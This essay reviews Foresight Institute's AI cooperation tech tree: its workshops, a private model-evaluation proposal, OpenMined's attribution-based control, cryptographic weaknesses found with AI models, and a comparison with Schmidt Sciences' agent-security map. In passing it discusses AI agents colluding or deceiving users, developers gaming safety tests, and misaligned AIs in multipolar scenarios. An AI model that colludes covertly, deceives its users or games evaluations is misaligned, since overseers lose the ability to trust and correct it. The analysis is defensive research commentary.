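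The winning projects in 2023 were automatic maps of public arguments, personal AI assistants that protect their users' privacy, and ways to prevent AI agents from colluding. The group working on collusion noted that measures against it could also prevent useful cooperation, and that tools for detecting secret coordination could be used for surveillance. The tree does not appear to have played a part in these discussions, and the workshop report mentions Foresight's trees only in Duettmann's biography.

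However, that workshop may have helped some people get grants. Keenan Pepper, then at the software company Salesforce, gave a talk proposing simple environments for studying AI agents that can affect their own machinery. By May 2024 Foresight had funded him to build "Embedded Agency Playgrounds". He might have applied anyway, but the organisers had encouraged participants to apply, and meeting a funder in person probably helps.

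The record for 2024 is less clear. Foresight Institute's *2024 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2024) lists a talk called "The Foresight Intelligent Cooperation Tech Tree" in its programme but has no summary of it. Someone may still have given the talk, because the report isn't a careful record and prints the same summary, about deepfakes, under two speakers' names. The speaker may have been Leonardis, who was presenting Foresight's trees in Washington that month. The event page lists him as a presenter, and the report has no summary of any talk by him.

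The 2024 report invited participants back for a 2025 edition, but Foresight Institute's *Workshops* lists no security and AI workshop that year. The institute therefore missed an obvious early chance to test the new tree with the specialists it was meant to serve. The next chance came in Berlin in July 2026, 13 months after the tree's launch.

The Berlin event offered the largest prize of the four and made its projects eligible for Foresight's grants. According to Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, it covered secure, private and cooperative AI, including a talk on using zero-knowledge proofs to verify safety properties. The event page doesn't mention the tree, although all these topics would fit on it and Karlsson, who provided the tree's software, was among the contributors. Participants agreed not to attribute comments to each other outside the workshop, except for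 some recorded talks, so they may have used the tree without any public record of it.

### Testing a model without seeing it

One of the 2024 proposals shows how a funder could connect a workshop project to the tree. A group called "Better Incentives" wanted to let outsiders evaluate AI models without seeing the weights. Its members included Dmitrii Usynin of Imperial College London and Mimee Xu of New York University, who both work on privacy in machine learning.

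Suppose a safety institute has 200 secret questions that test whether a model gives dangerous advice about biology. The developer could train the model to pass if the institute shared the questions, and someone might steal the model if the developer shared it. Secure multi-party computation could let them calculate the model's score together while keeping both the questions and the model's weights private. The group also wanted to use the technique to help buyers judge a dataset's value before paying for it, and to check the quality of the evaluations themselves.

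The score can still reveal something about the questions. A dishonest developer could submit a model that answers correctly only when a question mentions viruses. If the model scores 12 out of 200, the developer learns that at least 12 questions mention viruses. By submitting many such models, the developer could work out much of what the test covers. The institute would have to limit the number of attempts or publish less precise scores.

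The institute could also cheat if it saw the model's individual outputs. For example, a model might multiply a patient's age and blood pressure by one secret weight each and add the results. The institute could enter an invented patient with an age of 1 and a blood pressure of 0, and the output would equal the first weight. Large language models are far more complicated, but revealing only the total score is still safest.

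The developer might also submit a safe model for testing and sell a different one. To rule this out, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights and later prove that its service uses the same ones. This would require a zero-knowledge proof, and in 2025 such proofs did not yet scale to the most advanced models. Multi-party computation also makes a large model much slower to run.

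This project belongs partly to the tree's privacy goal and partly to its goal of transparent and verifiable AI, so a funder who followed only one branch could miss part of the problem.

The group's full proposal was a partnership between companies and governments, funded by bonds and a tax on data. Foresight's grants are far too small for that, but $30,000–100,000 might pay for a trial with a small open model and a few hundred private questions. The team could measure how long the test takes and what it costs, then compare it with asking a trusted auditor to run the model. If the auditor is much cheaper and both sides trust them, the cryptography may not be worth using.

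## How to judge the map

### Does it show how the parts fit together?

Most solutions on the tree, like the model-testing project, draw on several branches. Andrew Trask's main criticism, which he made in a 2026 talk to Foresight's seminar group, is about these combinations. In the abstract on the Foresight Institute's site, he calls the tree one of the clearest and most complete taxonomies of the field, but complains that it leaves the combinations "unresolved", so readers see which parts might go together but not what the finished system would be.

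Trask's praise counts for less than an outsider's would, because he founded OpenMined, which appears on the tree and is among Foresight's grantees. He also works at DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute's event page. The remedy he favours is OpenMined's main technical goal.

That remedy is attribution-based control. Trask and Strahm's definition, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, requires that data owners can decide which of an AI's predictions their data supports, and that users can decide which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. A hospital could let a cancer specialist's questions, but not an insurer's, draw on its records. A medical student could limit the sources to peer-reviewed journals. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* traces many problems, including those of privacy, copyright, misaligned values and concentrated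 power, to the lack of this control.

Today's models lack it because training involves copying and addition. Whoever hands over a copy of the data for training loses control of that copy. Training then adds the effects of many examples together in the same weights. OpenMined's position paper, *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025), illustrates this with small sums. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so nobody who sees only the 7 can tell which pair produced it.

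The paper proposes that a model blend only knowledge found in nearly every source, such as grammar and arithmetic. Information from a single source, such as a company's manufacturing process, could stay in a separate section of the model that the company controls. To sort the two, the paper suggests differential privacy, which filters out information that only a few sources contain. Engineers normally want to discard that information, but here it would go into the separate sections, where its owners could switch it on or off.

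Trask and Strahm describe how the privacy tools would fit around such a model. Each owner trains a section inside a secure enclave. A user's question goes encrypted to the owners' machines, secure multi-party computation combines the answers, and zero-knowledge proofs show that each machine ran the right calculation. Differential privacy limits what someone could learn by asking many questions. Trask wants the tree to show how tools fit together in this way. Doing so reveals a conflict that a list of methods would hide, because attribution requires people to see each source's influence and differential privacy makes that influence hard to detect.

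OpenMined's own writings differ on how close the design is to working. Trask and Strahm call it "an achievable present reality" and compare the extra computation it needs to that of encrypted web traffic. The more cautious position paper lists three hypotheses that still need testing: that networks can separate common from source-specific information, that developers can divide the source-specific part by owner, and that they can efficiently combine sections from different owners. It also reports that differential privacy cut a model's accuracy from 98.3 to 90 percent in a 2016 experiment on recognising handwritten digits, and that training on separate, dissimilar datasets cut another model's accuracy from 98.69 to 96.29 percent in 2018. The position paper's view is more believable, especially given the scaling limits on zero-knowledge proofs.

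Even a working version wouldn't unify the whole tree. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma have the same incentive to defect whether or not anyone can trace their training data, and an agent can deceive its user with facts from reliable sources.

Trask also asks what incentives would lead anyone to build an integrated system. He and Strahm blame the market for data. Buyers get a copy of the data and can use it to compete with the seller, so most owners keep their data to themselves. Trask and Strahm estimate that the largest AI training set of known size in 2025 was about 180 terabytes, while the world had digitised about 180 zettabytes, a billion times as much. Much of that must be useless for training, so the ratio overstates how much useful data is available. Still, attribution could let owners earn a royalty each time their data helped, which would give them a reason to share it.

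AI companies profit from data that their rivals don't have, so none has much reason to build a shared network. Trask and Strahm therefore want the US government to start one, as it did with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. An obstacle like this holds back many capabilities at once, so the tree's format has no obvious place for it.

In the tree's defence, no curator could work out every combination. Forty solutions would make 780 pairs, and larger groups would add many more. Choosing one integrated design would also turn a map of the field into a case for a single project, and hospitals that pool records need a different design from companies whose agents negotiate. Adding a few worked combinations, with the drawbacks of each, would answer most of Trask's complaint.

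An older criticism of tech trees is that they make progress look linear and predetermined. In Asterisk, the maker of a tree of past inventions accepts this criticism of the trees in games but defends using trees to show history. Real technologies build on earlier ones, and a diagram can show several predecessors for each. For example, the revolving mechanism of Colt's handgun inspired a camera that an astronomer built in 1874 to photograph Venus, and that camera led to the movie camera.

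That defence is weaker for a map of the future. In 1850, someone planning backwards from cinema would hardly have put handguns on the chart, and the maker of the historical tree concedes that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology. Security is especially hard to map because better defences provoke better attacks, which then require new defences. A historian can date each round, so the arrows still point forwards, but a planner doesn't know how many rounds there will be. Funders should therefore keep some money for work that isn't on the map.

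### Is it kept current?

Foresight called the 2025 tree a final iteration, and by January 2026 Coordination Network had marked the project as completed, with four contributors. In August 2026, Foresight still linked to the tree from its page on secure AI. The link is poor evidence of upkeep, because the same page had placeholder Latin text in place of a description of the Norm Hardy Prize. Neither Foresight's page nor Coordination Network's mentions a revision since the launch, so an entry probably dates from mid-2025 unless it shows otherwise.

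"Completed" may mean only that the builders delivered what the grant paid for. Some parts of the tree will stay relevant for a long time. For example, organisations will need some way to compute on hidden data for as long as they want to pool data without revealing it. The lists of labs will go out of date much sooner.

Readers can use recent findings in cryptography to check whether the map's technical entries are still current. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found using one of its AI models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

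In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They added that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the affected methods are weaker than expected or completely broken.

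Anthropic had also published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. It found theoretical weaknesses in two algorithms, including ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. But Johnson reports that the weaknesses aren't serious enough to stop people using either algorithm.

Neither company discussed Foresight's tree. The table below is therefore an inference from how methods in the tree's field usually work.

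| Method | Does it rest on a hard computation? | What an attacker could do if that computation became easy |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | No, but delivering the shares usually does | Read the shares in transit |
| Differential privacy | No, apart from how computers generate the noise | Predict the noise, if the generator is weak |
| Secure computation between two parties | Yes, for most tasks | Learn the other party's data |
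| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, usually a lattice problem | Read the encrypted data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Usually | Prove false statements |
| Smart contracts | Yes, for digital signatures | Spend other people's assets |
| Game theory for agents | No | Nothing new |

Secret sharing holds up best, because no amount of computing power can narrow down a missing share. But participants still have to send each other shares. In the hospital example, someone who read every message could subtract the shares hospital A received from the sum it published. That would reveal the share A had kept, and with it A's count. Hospitals would normally protect these messages with the same kinds of encryption used on the rest of the internet.

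For homomorphic encryption, the lattice papers probably matter more than the undisclosed weaknesses, since most current schemes rest on lattice problems. As soon as the encryption fails, someone who stored encrypted patient records years ago can read them. When a zero-knowledge proof system fails, the secrets behind old proofs often stay hidden, but nobody can trust new proofs.

These findings don't undermine the tree's goals or most of its capabilities. Its suggested solutions need review, though, because without revision the tree will soon recommend methods that its users are replacing. A curator could make that review easier by noting which assumption each cryptographic node relies on and what could replace it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency has urged operators of national security systems to speed up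 their move to quantum-resistant encryption and to build systems in which they can swap algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

### Is its premise sound?

The reader who asked after the launch what would stop people from building dangerous AI outside the cooperative system worried that any plan to stop them seems to depend on keeping private groups from getting enough chips. The number they need falls as research improves. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, inspectors who monitor every cluster of more than 1,000 chips would start to miss such systems after about seven years. The reader also expected that robots would eventually make hidden chip factories possible, so even perfect monitoring of chip sales would work only for a time.

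Smart contracts don't help here, because they bind only the people who use them.

Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a related problem at Foresight's May 2024 workshop. MIRI doubts that researchers will solve the technical alignment problem before someone builds human-level AI, so it wants regulation to give them more time. According to Foresight's summary, Thiergart thought unified regulation was more likely in a unipolar world. Several powers would each write their own rules and might race each other or lower their standards to compete, so they would need more international coordination. But she also saw advantages in a multipolar world, including more varied defences and possibly faster innovation.

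Foresight argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a future with a single controller. That controller might need strict surveillance to keep rivals from appearing, and nobody could correct it if it made a serious mistake. Foresight doesn't claim that a multipolar future is certain to be safer, or even that it is the more likely outcome.

Foresight proposes to deal with the outsider partly by making everyone else harder to attack. One of its examples is seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs isolated from each other. Engineers can use it to give each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who takes over one component doesn't gain control of the rest. This can work well against hacking, but it does nothing against an engineered disease, and Foresight acknowledges the risk that in a multipolar world a small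 group could kill a very large number of people.

Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, and also that at least one isn't. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of being well aligned, independently of the others. With a single AI, the chance of a bad outcome is 30 percent. With five, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one is well aligned and an 83 percent chance that at least one is misaligned. If one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, having five AIs is far more dangerous than having one. If the well-aligned AIs can contain the others whenever they are in the majority, having five is safer, with an 84 percent chance of a good outcome instead of 70. Developers use similar methods, so their AIs may well all be aligned or all be misaligned, which would weaken both effects.

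Foresight's case for preferring a multipolar future depends on defenders having the advantage, which it hasn't shown. The tree needs only a weaker premise, that several powers may end up with advanced AI whether or not anyone thinks it wise. Governments would then need to check each other's compliance with agreements without handing over their models, and work on the verification branch could help them. This work would also support the international coordination that Thiergart called for. A funder who worries mainly about groups outside any agreement would do better to fund other work, such as tracking computing power or defending against pandemics.

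### Comparison with the Schmidt Sciences map

The research funder Schmidt Sciences published a map of a neighbouring field, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), in the same month as the tree. The map is based on a workshop that Schmidt Sciences held with the think tank RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers only the security of AI agents: protecting them from attack, protecting what users entrust to them, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents.

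Within that narrower field, the Schmidt map is more helpful for planning. Nichols and colleagues explain why obvious solutions fail, and they label each proposed action as an open problem or as a need for research, engineering or communication. A funder can use the labels to decide whether to look for academics or engineers. Foresight mentions nothing similar in its description of the tree. The Schmidt map also includes some of the connections that Trask found missing from the tree. For example, agents need a verifiable identity before others can judge how far to trust them, and an inventory of an agent's components depends on a good way to track versions.

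The tree covers more topics than the Schmidt map, including private collaboration between organisations. It also lists who is working on each part, whereas the Schmidt map only mentions some existing projects. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nichols and colleagues consulted Schroeder de Witt, a Foresight grantee.

Nichols and colleagues asked which security tasks are critical yet unlikely to become commercial products, though they did not rank their proposals. One candidate is a realistic, standardised environment for testing agents, which they recommend because researchers now struggle to compare results. A funder could take that proposal from the Schmidt map and use the tree to find groups that might build it.
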